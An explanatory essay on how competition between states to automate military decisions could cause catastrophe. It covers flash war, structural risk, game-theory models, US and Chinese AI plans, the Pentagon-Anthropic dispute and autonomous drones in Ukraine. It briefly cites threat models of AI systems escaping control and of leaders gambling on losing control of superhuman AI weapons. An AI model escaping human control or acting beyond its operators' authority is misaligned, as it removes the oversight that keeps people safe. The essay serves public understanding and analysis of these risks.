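# How a military AI race could cause catastrophe: autonomous weapons, machine-speed escalation and delegated command

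## The claim and the terms it uses

A military AI race is a competition between states to use artificial intelligence in their armed forces sooner or better than their rivals. The uses include software that analyses intelligence and recommends actions to commanders, tools for attacking and defending computer networks, and drones and missiles that find targets with little or no human help. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025), all nine nuclear-armed states are investing in military AI while they modernise their nuclear forces. They want faster decisions, better information, and machines that keep working when an enemy disrupts the radio link.

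Some researchers argue that the military AI race itself could cause a catastrophe that nobody chose, even if no one misuses the technology and every system does what its operators set it to do. Many other fears about military AI involve misuse, such as a terrorist using a swarm of explosive drones, or a machine that attacks its makers.

### The 2023 statement

The best-known version of the claim is in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. They sort the dangers by source: people who use AI to do harm, organisations that have accidents, AI systems that escape control, and races, in which competition pushes everyone to deploy AI unsafely even though this serves nobody's interest. They rate races, corporate and military together, as the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe, meaning one from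 which humanity could not recover.

Hendrycks and colleagues begin their account of the military race with lethal autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. They call these weapons an "on-ramp" to catastrophe rather than a catastrophe in themselves. Such weapons kill faster, and they let a government attack without risking its own soldiers, which removes one reason for leaders to hesitate.

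The next concern is cyberwarfare. In 2015, Russian military hackers cut the power to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine for several hours. AI could make such attacks more frequent and hide who launched them. A victim that cannot identify its attacker may strike back at the wrong country and draw it into the war. The three researchers leave open whether AI will help attackers more than defenders. If defenders gain more, this part of the argument is considerably weaker.

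The core of Hendrycks and colleagues' case is what they call automated warfare. AI speeds up combat, which makes it harder for people to follow, so commanders hand over more decisions. Some of those decisions may concern retaliation. A 2014 leak described MonsterMind, a US National Security Agency program for detecting and blocking cyberattacks without human help, and suggested that a later version might retaliate by itself. If several states automated retaliation, a false alarm could grow into a war before anyone stepped in. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect new weapons to make the balance of power harder to assess, so that states misjudge their chances and fight wars they would otherwise have avoided.

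According to the last part of the account, leaders who could see this coming might still go along with it, because a government may accept some risk of extinction to avoid a defeat it thinks nearly certain.

In a short story that combines these parts, military officials fear a surprise attack too fast for their procedures, so they reluctantly give machines more control over retaliation. They know the machines could malfunction and would prefer that every country automated less, but they don't trust their rivals to hold back. One system then detects an attack that is not happening and "retaliates". The other side's systems strike back, and the war ends before officials on either side understand how it began.

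In 2023, the support for these claims was mostly analogy, drawn from a stock-market crash in 2010, a false nuclear alarm in 1983 that a Soviet officer chose not to believe, and a leak about one American cyber program. None of these cases involved two automated forces escalating against each other. The evidence has not improved much since. Horowitz (2026), a political scientist, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the integration of AI into nuclear forces is still at too early a stage to assess its effect on stability empirically.

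### Machine speed and structural risk

The worries about speed and competition both predate 2023. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, was using the phrase "flash war" in 2015. His *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), given for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, pointed out that countries are unlikely to share their algorithms, so nobody can test in advance how two rival systems will behave when they meet. His *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) added that regulators can halt trading on a stock exchange, but nobody can call "time out" in a war.

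By 2018 he was also citing Chinese military academics who speculated about a "battlefield singularity", a point at which combat moves faster than humans can make decisions (*A Million Mistakes a Second*, Foreign Policy, 2018). He later told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation with a podcast, that he thought it might take several decades.

The other root is the idea of structural risk. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected to dividing AI dangers into misuse and accidents, because both labels direct attention to the last step in the causal chain, either the person who did wrong or the machine that failed. They suggest that it may be more useful to ask why a slope became so steep than to ask what set off the avalanche. A structural risk is harm that arises from the actors' situation, meaning their incentives, fears and options. As a rough test, a danger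 is structural if it would stay about the same even if one of the actors behaved better.

Their historical example is the outbreak of the First World War. Europe's railways ran on interlocking timetables, so a country had to mobilise quickly and completely or hardly at all. According to one prominent interpretation, this helped turn a crisis in which many decisions were defensive into a general war, even though the trains ran as their planners intended. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, so the example illustrates what a structural cause would look like but doesn't prove that the railways were one.

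A more everyday example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough to stop, but engineers had switched off its emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would look bad beside competitors' cars. The death was an accident, but better engineers alone would not have removed the competitive pressure that led to it. Legislatures and courts can change such pressures within a country, but there is no equivalent authority between countries, which is why Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought the military version of the problem was harder.

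They also described how AI could lead to war even if no autonomous weapon is fired. Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. If AI helps one state track another's hidden missiles and submarines, the second state may feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis, even if its aims are purely defensive.

### In the loop and on the loop

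Much of the argument depends on how much control a person still has over a weapon. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person to approve each attack. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a person stops it. When nobody can intervene in time, the human is out of the loop. Scharre gives the example of a thermostat in an empty house, whose owner finds out whether it worked only after coming home.

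These labels apply to tasks, and one machine may perform several. A self-driving car steers and changes lanes by itself, while its passenger chooses the destination. Similarly, a missile may home in on a ship by itself after a person has chosen that ship. It becomes an autonomous weapon when it chooses the particular target itself. An autonomous weapon can be a very simple device, such as a mine.

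In Scharre's analysis, safety depends on how much damage a failing system can do before somebody corrects it. The amount of damage depends on the system's task and on how long the correction takes. A person on the loop needs time to notice that something is wrong, understand it and send a command. If the exchange lasts ten seconds and the person needs thirty, the supervision has no effect, even though the system is still officially under human supervision. By 2015 at least thirty countries had defensive weapons with human-supervised modes of this kind, for shooting down rockets and missiles that arrive too fast or in numbers too large for human operators to handle.

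Delegation means giving a machine a decision that a commander or soldier used to make, whether formally or in practice. A driver who follows every satnav instruction has in practice delegated the choice of route, even though they are still steering.

### Accidental escalation, inadvertent escalation and flash war

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. The RAND Corporation's 2008 study *Dangerous Thresholds* adds that at least one participant must see the change as crossing a significant line. The two sides may draw these lines in different places.

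Accidental escalation starts with an event nobody intended, such as a malfunction or a mistaken attack. For example, on 24 August 1940 a few German bombers hit London by mistake. The British bombed Berlin the following night, which contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz.

Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side acts deliberately but is surprised by the other side's reaction. In 1950, United Nations forces advanced into North Korea after considering and dismissing the possibility that China would intervene. China did intervene, and the war went on for two more years. The choice of weapon alone can provoke an unexpected reaction. In Bosnia in 1995, NATO planners used cruise missiles against an air-defence site for purely practical reasons, but Serbian leaders saw this as a major escalation.

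The RAND study compares escalation to a treacherous slope rather than the ladder strategists often picture, because escalation can be unintended and "you cannot fall up a ladder." Threats can deter deliberate escalation, but they don't prevent escalation caused by a mechanical fault or a misunderstanding. Preventing mechanical faults requires reliable equipment and good procedures. Preventing misunderstandings requires telling the other side which actions would cross a line, which states dislike doing because it can mean admitting where they are weak.

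Autonomous weapons could cause both kinds of escalation. A drone might sink a fishing boat by accident after mistaking it for a warship. It might also follow its instructions and close in on an intruder, which the other side could take for the start of an attack. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, argues that the United States and China run a higher risk of both because they have no settled way of signalling to each other with such weapons.

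A flash war is a spiral of automated attacks and counter-attacks that grows too fast for people to stop. It resembles the feedback when a microphone is held in front of its own loudspeaker, where a small noise is quickly amplified into a shriek although nothing in the equipment is broken. Some writers use the term more loosely. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American officers, imagined a flash war that ended in a limited nuclear exchange in the western Pacific. In their scenario, neither side had deployed fully autonomous weapons, and the leaders authorised the exchange themselves.

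### Bad interaction, error and disobedience

Debates about military AI often fail to distinguish three different failures. One is bad interaction, in which each system works as specified but the systems cause harm by how they respond to each other. For example, two border-defence systems might each pass their own tests, but if both have orders to answer fire with slightly heavier fire, an exchange between them could escalate.

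An obedient system, one that pursues what its operators set it to do, can also make a plain error. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot at friendly aircraft in two of their 11 engagements, or 18 percent. In one of the two, the system had mistaken a Tornado jet for an incoming missile. Sixty batteries were operating while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, which created millions of opportunities for a mistake, so even a very low error rate was enough. Humans were in the loop both times. They failed to prevent the shootings but halted the system before it could shoot down more aircraft, which Scharre thinks a fully autonomous version could have gone on to do.

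Most discussion of AI catastrophe concerns disobedience, in which a system pursues aims of its own. Hendrycks and colleagues give it a separate chapter, though they blur the line a little by including the risk of losing control over superhuman AI weapons among the gambles that generals might take. The claim about military competition needs only error and bad interaction. Their story uses both, since one system malfunctions and all the others then work as designed.

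This makes the claim easier to believe in one respect, since the dangers of autonomous weapons require fewer assumptions about future technology than those of superintelligence (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024). It also means that making AI more obedient would not remove the problem, because the systems would be obeying two sides that are enemies of each other.

### Five links, each of which can fail

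The claim describes a chain of events in which rivals compete and delegate decisions to machines, the machines interact faster than people can follow, and a clash between them escalates into a catastrophe.

The probability of the whole chain is the product of five probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. The total is about 3 percent if each step has a 50 percent chance, and 59 percent if each has a 90 percent chance. These inputs are arbitrary, but they show how two people who differ moderately on each step can reach very different totals. The chain also omits some routes to catastrophe, such as the pressure to strike first that would result if AI exposed a rival's hidden missiles, which requires neither delegation nor fast interaction.

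Competing states can still reach agreements. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed during the Cold War. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons.

Delegation can stall because armed forces have their own reasons to avoid it. They want weapons that work, they test them, and leaders dislike giving up options in a crisis. Horowitz therefore argues that many warnings assume oddly self-defeating behaviour. He expects a nuclear state to be less likely to automate dangerously the more confident it is in its second-strike capability. This gives little reassurance about a state that fears losing its arsenal in a first strike.

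Software can choose a target in a fraction of a second, but a ship or missile still takes minutes or hours to reach it, and in that time someone might telephone the other side. There is hardly any such delay in cyberspace, or in defence against missiles that are already close.

Escalation is also less automatic than the word "spiral" suggests. CNAS's *Wars Are Not Accidents* (2024) argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that leaders often step back. Soviet troops shot down an American spy plane during the Cuban missile crisis, and the United States did not strike back. In 2024 Iran launched a massive drone and missile attack on Israel, and no full-scale war between the two followed. This is probably the best evidence against the claim, but in each of these cases people decided whether to respond and had time to do so. The cases are much less informative about a clash in which people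 have already delegated that decision to machines.

Even a clash that escalates may stop far short of a global catastrophe. In *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) use that term for serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, such as a pathogen killing hundreds of millions of people. They find it hard to describe a plausible way for autonomous weapons to cause such damage directly. They worry instead that a machine's mistake at a border could lead to attacks on cities or the use of nuclear weapons.

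## Why competing militaries hand decisions to machines

### How speed and delegation feed each other

A missile that appears 30 kilometres from a warship and flies at 300 metres per second arrives in 100 seconds. At three times that speed it arrives in about 33 seconds, and if five come at once the crew has less than seven seconds for each. People cannot work that fast, so armed forces have had automatic modes in their air and missile defences since at least the 1980s. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, Scharre called this a very narrow domain of machine control. He expects that domain to grow until something similar might operate along an entire front.

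Armed forces often describe combat as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, a scheme devised by the US Air Force colonel John Boyd. The side that completes the cycle faster can act while the other is still working out what happened. Suppose a force takes ten minutes to find a target, ten to decide and ten to strike. If better sensors and faster missiles cut finding and striking to one minute each, the cycle takes 12 minutes, ten of which are the human decision. A commander who wants to go much faster can then do so only by shortening that decision.

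If software makes the decision almost instantly, the cycle drops to about two minutes. An enemy that still needs 12 minutes then has a strong reason to automate too. Once it does, the first side has lost its lead and looks for another way to save time. The advantage comes from being faster than the other side, so no fixed speed is enough to secure it.

Militaries also hand decisions to machines because there is too much information, and there are too many weapons, for people to manage directly. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that sensors now produce more data than people can make sense of in time, so commanders need AI to see what is going on. Nobody can give direct orders to 10,000 soldiers, which is why armies have platoons, companies and battalions. Scharre told Rodriguez that a networked swarm of 10,000 drones could coordinate without that hierarchy, and that the people in charge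 might be left adjusting its general instructions, like a coach on the sidelines.

Most weapons still take time to reach their targets, so the pressure to hand decisions to machines should be strongest where there is almost no delay, in cyberspace and last-second missile defence. Faster strikes don't necessarily speed up a war. In Ukraine, drones watch the front so closely that neither side can gather troops for an assault without being seen, and Scharre thinks this has helped keep the front lines static. When he spoke, people still controlled most of those drones remotely.

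### A game between two states

A simple game with invented numbers shows why two states might both automate even if both would prefer that neither did. Each state chooses whether to let machines make decisions to fire. A state that automates alone gains a military advantage worth 10, and the other state loses 10. Each state that automates also adds 5 to the expected harm that both face from an accidental war. Expected harm is the harm multiplied by its probability, so 5 could mean a 1 percent chance of a harm worth 500.

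If neither state automates, both get 0. If only one automates, it gets 10 minus 5, or +5, and its rival gets −15. If both automate, the advantages cancel, the two losses of 5 add up, and each state gets −10.

If a government's rival holds back, the government gets +5 by automating and 0 by holding back too. If the rival automates, the government loses 10 by automating and 15 by holding back. Automating is better for it in either case, and the same is true for the rival, so both automate and end up at −10 when they could have had 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither government has misjudged anything. Each one's automation does 10 worth of damage in total, but half of it falls on the other side.

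If the added cost is *c* instead of 5, automating changes a state's own result by 10 − *c*, whatever the rival does. A state therefore does better by holding back whenever *c* exceeds 10. If *c* is 12, a state that automates alone loses 2, and a state facing an automated rival loses 22 by holding back but 24 by automating too. Governments that believed this would hold back without a treaty. Horowitz says that many warnings assume self-defeating behaviour, which in effect means that he expects armed forces to notice when *c* is above 10.

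The game changes if the danger arises only when both sides automate, as with two border-defence systems that are harmless until they interact. Suppose this danger lowers each state's payoff by 20.

| | Each automating state adds a cost of 5 to both | A cost of 20 to each, only if both automate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither automates | 0 each | 0 each |
| Only state A automates | A +5, B −15 | A +10, B −10 |
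| Both automate | −10 each | −20 each |

The best choice now depends on the rival. Against a state that holds back, automating pays +10. Against one that has already automated, holding back is better, because losing 10 beats losing 20. This is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. The stable outcomes are the ones in which exactly one state automates, and each wants to be that state. It therefore pays to automate early and make sure the rival knows. If both try this at the same time, they get the disaster. (If the joint danger costs less than 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma again, with a larger temptation than before.)

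Making a clash more destructive does less to deter automation in this game than in the original. Even if a clash between two automated forces meant a loss of 1,000, a state whose rival held back would still gain 10 by automating, because the danger arises only when both automate. In the original game, any loss above 10 made both states hold back. A general who is convinced that flash wars are possible might therefore conclude that the important thing is to automate first. Real systems probably fall somewhere between the two games, because a single automated force can also fire on a human-run one by mistake.

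Both versions assume the states choose only once. Suppose instead they play the original game every year, and each holds back until the other cheats, then automates for good. Cheating brings +5 for one year and −10 in every year after that. Restraint is then the better choice for any state that values each year at least a third as much as the year before it. If the rival needs two years to notice the cheating, that threshold rises from a third to 58 percent. Cheating is hard to detect. Scharre notes that a country can count its rival's aircraft and tanks, but has no good way to find out whose swarming algorithm is better except by fighting.

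### Risking extinction to avoid defeat

Hendrycks and colleagues give an extreme example in which military leaders think that more autonomous weapons would bring a 10 percent chance of losing control of superhuman AI weapons, while holding back would bring a 99 percent chance of losing a war. They argue that such leaders might rationally accept a 10 percent chance of human extinction.

Whether militaries should automate depends on how much worse extinction is than defeat. If automating eliminates the risk of defeat, the gamble is worth taking as long as extinction is less than 9.9 times as bad as defeat. Anyone who cares about all of humanity will think extinction is far worse than that, but a ruler who expects to be killed after losing the war may see little difference between extinction and defeat.

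This reasoning depends mostly on the 99 percent figure, though. Suppose instead that holding back raises the chance of defeat only from 50 to 60 percent. Leaders who automate accept a 10 percent chance of extinction and lose in half of the remaining cases, so their chance of defeat is 45 percent. That is 15 percentage points lower than if they held back, so automating is worthwhile only if extinction is less than 1.5 times as bad as defeat.

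The example also assumes that war is certain. If the chance of war is only 10 percent, holding back carries a 9.9 percent chance of defeat, while AI weapons that could also escape control in peacetime still carry a 10 percent chance of extinction. Automating then makes sense only for someone who thinks defeat is worse than extinction. The rival may also make the same calculation. If both sides automate, much of the advantage disappears, and two independent 10 percent risks combine to 19 percent.

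The historical evidence is mixed on how much risk leaders will accept to avoid losing. They have run enormous risks before: President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". But he and Khrushchev made a deal to end that crisis. The United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union lost in Afghanistan without using nuclear weapons, though neither defeat threatened the losing country's survival.

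A state with a secure second-strike capability is very hard to conquer, so it would be odd for Washington or Beijing to expect that falling behind in AI would almost certainly destroy their country. The argument better fits a weaker state with a powerful enemy, or a nuclear state that thinks its missiles will soon be easy to find. But a military race doesn't depend on states expecting destruction, since both states in the game above automated to gain an ordinary advantage.

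### What the United States has announced

American policy now explicitly favours speed in this trade-off. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, secretary of the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), issued a memorandum titled *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Department of War, 2026). He wants an "AI-first" fighting force and writes that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, that "speed wins", and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

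Alignment usually means that an AI system does what its makers intend. Hegseth doesn't define the word, and he gives no estimate of either risk. In terms of the game, he asserts that *c* is below 10.

He orders seven projects. Swarm Forge is to pair elite combat units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting with AI and against it. Agent Network is to develop AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to hitting it. Open Arsenal is supposed to turn intelligence into weapons within hours. GenAI.mil gives three million soldiers and civilian staff access to leading commercial AI models.

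Hegseth wants the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release. He tells the department to remove "blockers" in areas including testing and certification, and sets up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI or autonomous systems face a funding review. The U.S. Navy has its own strategy for an "AI-first" fleet that makes "faster, better decisions".

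Most of this concerns the speed of adoption rather than the speed of combat. Hegseth does not order anyone to remove people from decisions to fire, and the Pentagon's separate directive on autonomous weapons still requires human judgement over the use of force. Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, an article for the US National Defense University, nevertheless see the initiative as reconfiguring decision-making authority. That seems plausible for Agent Network, which would put AI agents at every stage up to the strike. The more immediate effect is probably that soldiers receive systems that have been tested less.

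### Chinese plans and the "battlefield singularity"

Chinese officers were writing about the same pressure years earlier. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) surveyed Chinese-language sources on how the People's Liberation Army (PLA) thought about AI. The PLA had struggled to keep up when information technology changed warfare, and it feared a second "generational gap" with the American military. It expected a shift to "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI would be as important as information technology is today. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the science and technology commission of China's top military body, warned that "whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!" Much of the excitement came from the program AlphaGo's 2016 victory over Lee Sedol, a champion of the board game Go. PLA strategists took this as proof that machines could handle the kind of thinking that command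 requires.

Some of these officers and academics speculated that warfare would reach the battlefield "singularity" that Scharre later cited, and that commanders would then move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop". But Kania found no formal PLA strategy for AI at the time.

China has since made this general direction national policy. Its five-year plan for 2026–30, adopted in March 2026, prioritises the move to intelligentised warfare, according to the defence publisher Janes. The Jamestown Foundation's *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* notes that no earlier five-year plan under Xi Jinping had mentioned unmanned and intelligent warfare. The EurAsian Times (2026) reported that articles in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, describe decision-making as accelerating from "carbon-based" to "silicon-based".

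A military's procurement requests are better evidence of what it wants than its slogans. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) drew on more than 9,000 public requests in which the PLA invited companies to bid for AI-related work in 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted software to predict political unrest, recommend targets and speed up decisions. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once at distances of over 200 miles. Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. None was for a major weapons system. The data exclude classified purchases, so they may leave out the most important projects.

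In a recent PLA exercise, a system from the state arms maker Norinco dispatched drones, tracked targets and assigned strikes, according to Defense One's *New products show China’s quest to automate battle* (2025).

The PLA has a special reason to want such tools, which it sees as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. Its command culture is highly centralised. Kania describes senior commanders who distrust their subordinates and bypass several levels of command to direct individual units. This centralisation could make the PLA less willing to delegate decisions to machines, or more willing, since a general who doesn't trust a young captain may well trust software that headquarters has configured.

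In China, the PLA's own newspaper has also warned that autonomous decision-making may struggle in fast-changing combat where human intuition still matters, as the American think tank FPRI (2025) reported. The Takshashila Institution's *What’s so Intelligent About China’s Warfare?* (2026) describes a gap between what the PLA has demonstrated and what it expects, and argues that PLA writers often treat AI as a shortcut around the military's lack of combat experience.

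Each country's plans also help to justify the other's. PLA researchers closely followed the Pentagon's earlier AI initiatives and wrote several articles about Deep Green, an American research programme from the mid-2000s that never produced a weapon. It was meant to predict how a battle would develop and keep the enemy "firmly inside our decision cycle". Hegseth's strategy in turn calls for staying ahead of "AI-enabled adversaries".

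### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon also clashed with Anthropic, one of its suppliers, over what AI may do in war. It had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). It then asked the companies to allow the use of their AI for "all lawful purposes". Hegseth's January strategy makes similar wording standard in the department's AI contracts.

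Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but said that current frontier AI was "simply not reliable enough" to power them. This objection would no longer apply if the models became reliable.

On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth ordered the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge sided with the company (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon on a separate designation under a different law (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*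 (2026)). The majority held that it was the secretary's job to weigh the risks of new technology (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree.

An April order from the D.C. Circuit states that Anthropic's refusal prompted the designation, so the Pentagon was willing to lose a major supplier over the restrictions. It wanted the option to do what they prohibited, but that doesn't show it planned to. The government's argument was about authority. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Todd Blanche of the Justice Department as saying that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company".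 The Congressional Research Service wrote in April that no frontier model was publicly known to be inside an autonomous weapon.

The dispute does show that companies within a single country can face a version of the two-state game. A company that refuses to allow a military use of its AI gives up business, and its refusal changes little if a competitor allows it. Three other companies had the same kind of contract, and the Pentagon was already planning to put xAI's Grok on its classified networks.

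### Would commanders give up control?

Many officers don't want to hand decisions to machines. Scharre told Rodriguez that senior American officers generally say they want humans in the loop, even though official policy doesn't require it. Armed forces have seldom used the automatic modes of their air defences in combat. Even a general who isn't worried about humanity has reason to be wary of an unreliable weapon, because it wastes ammunition and can kill friendly troops.

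The usual reply to officers' reluctance to hand decisions to machines is that they may have no choice. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence who promoted AI in the military, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors turned to "Terminators" whose "decisions are bad, but they're faster". Scharre argues that experience in combat will override officers' conservatism, as it did when cavalrymen were unenthusiastic about tanks. On this view, the reluctance will last until a war shows that the machines win, or until someone becomes afraid enough that they will.

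Speed can make up for bad judgement, as Work's question implies, but only sometimes. A correct decision about an incoming missile is useless if it comes too late, but in a planned strike on a command post, speed does not make up for a bad decision. Militaries will therefore probably delegate most in missile defence, in cyberspace and in drones that have lost their radio link, and much less in decisions about whether to start a war. Scharre expects militaries to adopt AI fastest in cyberwarfare.

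Commanders' caution also depends on institutions that test weapons and find their faults, and Hegseth wants to speed up testing. This caution will also weaken as the technology improves, because officers lose their main reason for refusing a machine once it clearly beats people at a narrow task. Plain errors would then be rarer, but the danger of bad interactions would remain.

### Is it an arms race?

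Hegseth's strategy uses the phrase "AI arms race". Scharre says the phrase doesn't fit military spending, since AI accounts for roughly 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget. He prefers "adoption competition" because he thinks the winner will be the military that works out how to use AI, regardless of who has it first, as was the case with tanks and aircraft.

Military spending on AI is growing quickly from a low base. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* cites estimates that it doubled worldwide from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023, and will grow about 33 percent a year to reach $38.8 billion by 2028. The 2023 figure is less than half a percent of global military spending. These totals probably understate the effort, because private investors pay for most of the underlying technology. Hegseth plans to draw on the "hundreds of billions" that companies are investing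 in AI.

Budgets are a poor measure of the danger of catastrophe anyway, because switching an air-defence system to automatic costs nothing and cutting a year of testing saves money. The danger depends on whether each side delegates more to machines, or checks them less, because it believes the other is doing so. Scharre himself warns of an "arms race in speed", and "arms race" seems the right term for that. There is good evidence that the United States and China are hurrying to adopt AI partly because of each other, but much weaker evidence that either has yet handed decisions to fire to machines for the same reason.

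## Lethal autonomous weapons and the decision to go to war

### The steps of an attack

Attacking a target whose position isn't known in advance takes four steps. A person or machine has to search an area, classify the objects in it (as tanks or tractors, for example), select one to attack, and engage it by steering a weapon there and detonating it. The pilot of an ordinary remote-controlled drone does all four through a video link and can call off the attack until the last second.

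Software can take over some of these steps and leave the rest to the pilot. If it only searches and classifies, it draws a box around a possible target on the pilot's screen. If it only engages, the pilot marks a target and the drone steers itself the rest of the way, which engineers call final or terminal guidance. A drone with only final guidance is not an autonomous weapon, because a person picked the target. If the software also selects the target, the last human decision comes at launch, when someone decides where to send the drone, what kinds of object it may attack and how long it may search.

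The decision to launch an autonomous weapon can limit what it attacks tightly or hardly at all, depending on where it is sent. Suppose the software mistakes one harmless object in 1,000 for a target. A drone that passes over ten harmless objects on a nearly empty stretch of front has about a 1 percent chance of finding a false target. Over a town with 20,000 such objects, the same software would find about 20 false targets, so the error rate alone is not enough to judge the weapon.

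Jamming can cut a drone off from its pilot in the middle of an attack by drowning out the radio link with noise. Hills or buildings can also block the signal as the drone descends. The designers have to decide in advance whether the drone will then give up, carry on towards the target the pilot marked, or start looking for a target by itself. A drone designed to look for its own target may have a human in the loop only until the enemy switches on a jammer.

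Even with a working link, the pilot may not be checking much. In *Знайшов – уразив*, Martyshchenko's report for Radio Svoboda, one user praised AI guidance because the software can spot a target a kilometre away that the pilot may not see at all. If pilots approve a box on a screen before they can make out what is in it, they are formally in the loop but have delegated the job of identifying the target to the software.

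### What Ukraine and Russia are using

Drones carry out 95 percent of battlefield strikes, according to Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, quoted in Thomas's *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (2026). Most of the autonomy on these drones helps a pilot rather than replacing one. An analyst from a Ukrainian drone regiment, cited in 24 Kanal's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), describes growing use of drones that can finish an attack after jamming has cut off the operator. AI also helps drones navigate and recognise targets, but it cannot yet fully replace the operator, according to UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026).

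Ukraine's National Guard avoids jamming by using fibre-optic drones. These unreel a thin cable that carries the picture and the commands, so there is no radio signal to jam and the pilot stays in control until impact. Vivdych (2026) reported in *20% to 70%* that they now make up 70 percent of the drones the Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Jamming therefore does not force an army to automate, but a cable limits a drone's range, can snag, and doesn't reduce the number of pilots an army needs.

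Cases of weapons selecting their own targets are much harder to document. For years the standard example came from Libya. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that forces allied with the Libyan government had used Kargu-2 drones, made by the Turkish company STM, against retreating troops and convoys in 2020. The panel said such weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find". Many newspapers took this to mean that a drone had found and killed people without an operator choosing them.

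The Libyan case is at best a possible first use. The panel described what the drones could do, but it did not establish that anyone had used the autonomous mode in that attack or that a Kargu-2 had killed anybody. STM's chief executive said an operator had to approve each attack. Attacking without a data link is also consistent with final guidance, because a drone needs no link to follow a target that a pilot has already marked.

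A stronger claim concerns a Ukrainian test two years ago. A manufacturer confirmed that ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers reportedly died. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), which summarises a *New Scientist* report, calls the test a one-off. The account comes from the manufacturer, which has an interest in showing that its product works.

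In September 2025, Ukraine reportedly used groups of three drones that decided when and how to attack (Firstpost, *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how*, 2025). Dividing up an attack is a smaller decision than choosing its target, so this report alone does not show that the drones were autonomous weapons.

The best-documented case is Russia's Molniya, a cheap plywood attack drone with a range of up to 40 km. The standard version needs a pilot and a radio link, which Ukraine can detect and jam. The AI version needs neither (Euromaidan Press, *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected*, 2026), so Ukraine has to shoot it down.

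On 6 July 2026 one of these drones exploded near a filling station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people, including a 19-year-old student. *The New York Times* reconstructed the attack with specialists who had examined the wreckage. According to The Insider's summary of the findings, the operators directed the drone to the filling station, and its software selected a target during the last stretch of the flight. The designers had apparently trained the software to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded before it reached its target.

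The drone's small Nvidia computer was unencrypted, so investigators could read its memory. According to dev.ua, they found pictures of the terrain, which let a drone navigate by camera when satellite navigation is jammed, and code containing templates of targets. Nvidia doesn't sell the computer in Russia, but buyers can get it on resale markets. Apart from the software, building a weapon like this takes plywood and a commercial computer, so it is very hard to stop people from getting one.

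Experts believe the three Ukrainians were the first people Russia has killed without a human in the loop, according to Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026). Russian operators had chosen to attack a filling station in a city and left the software to pick an object there. Some analysts said the attack left a machine to determine what counts as a legitimate target, which seems to overstate the machine's role. Bad steering seems to have been the immediate cause of the deaths, but the drone had picked its own target and nobody could call it off.

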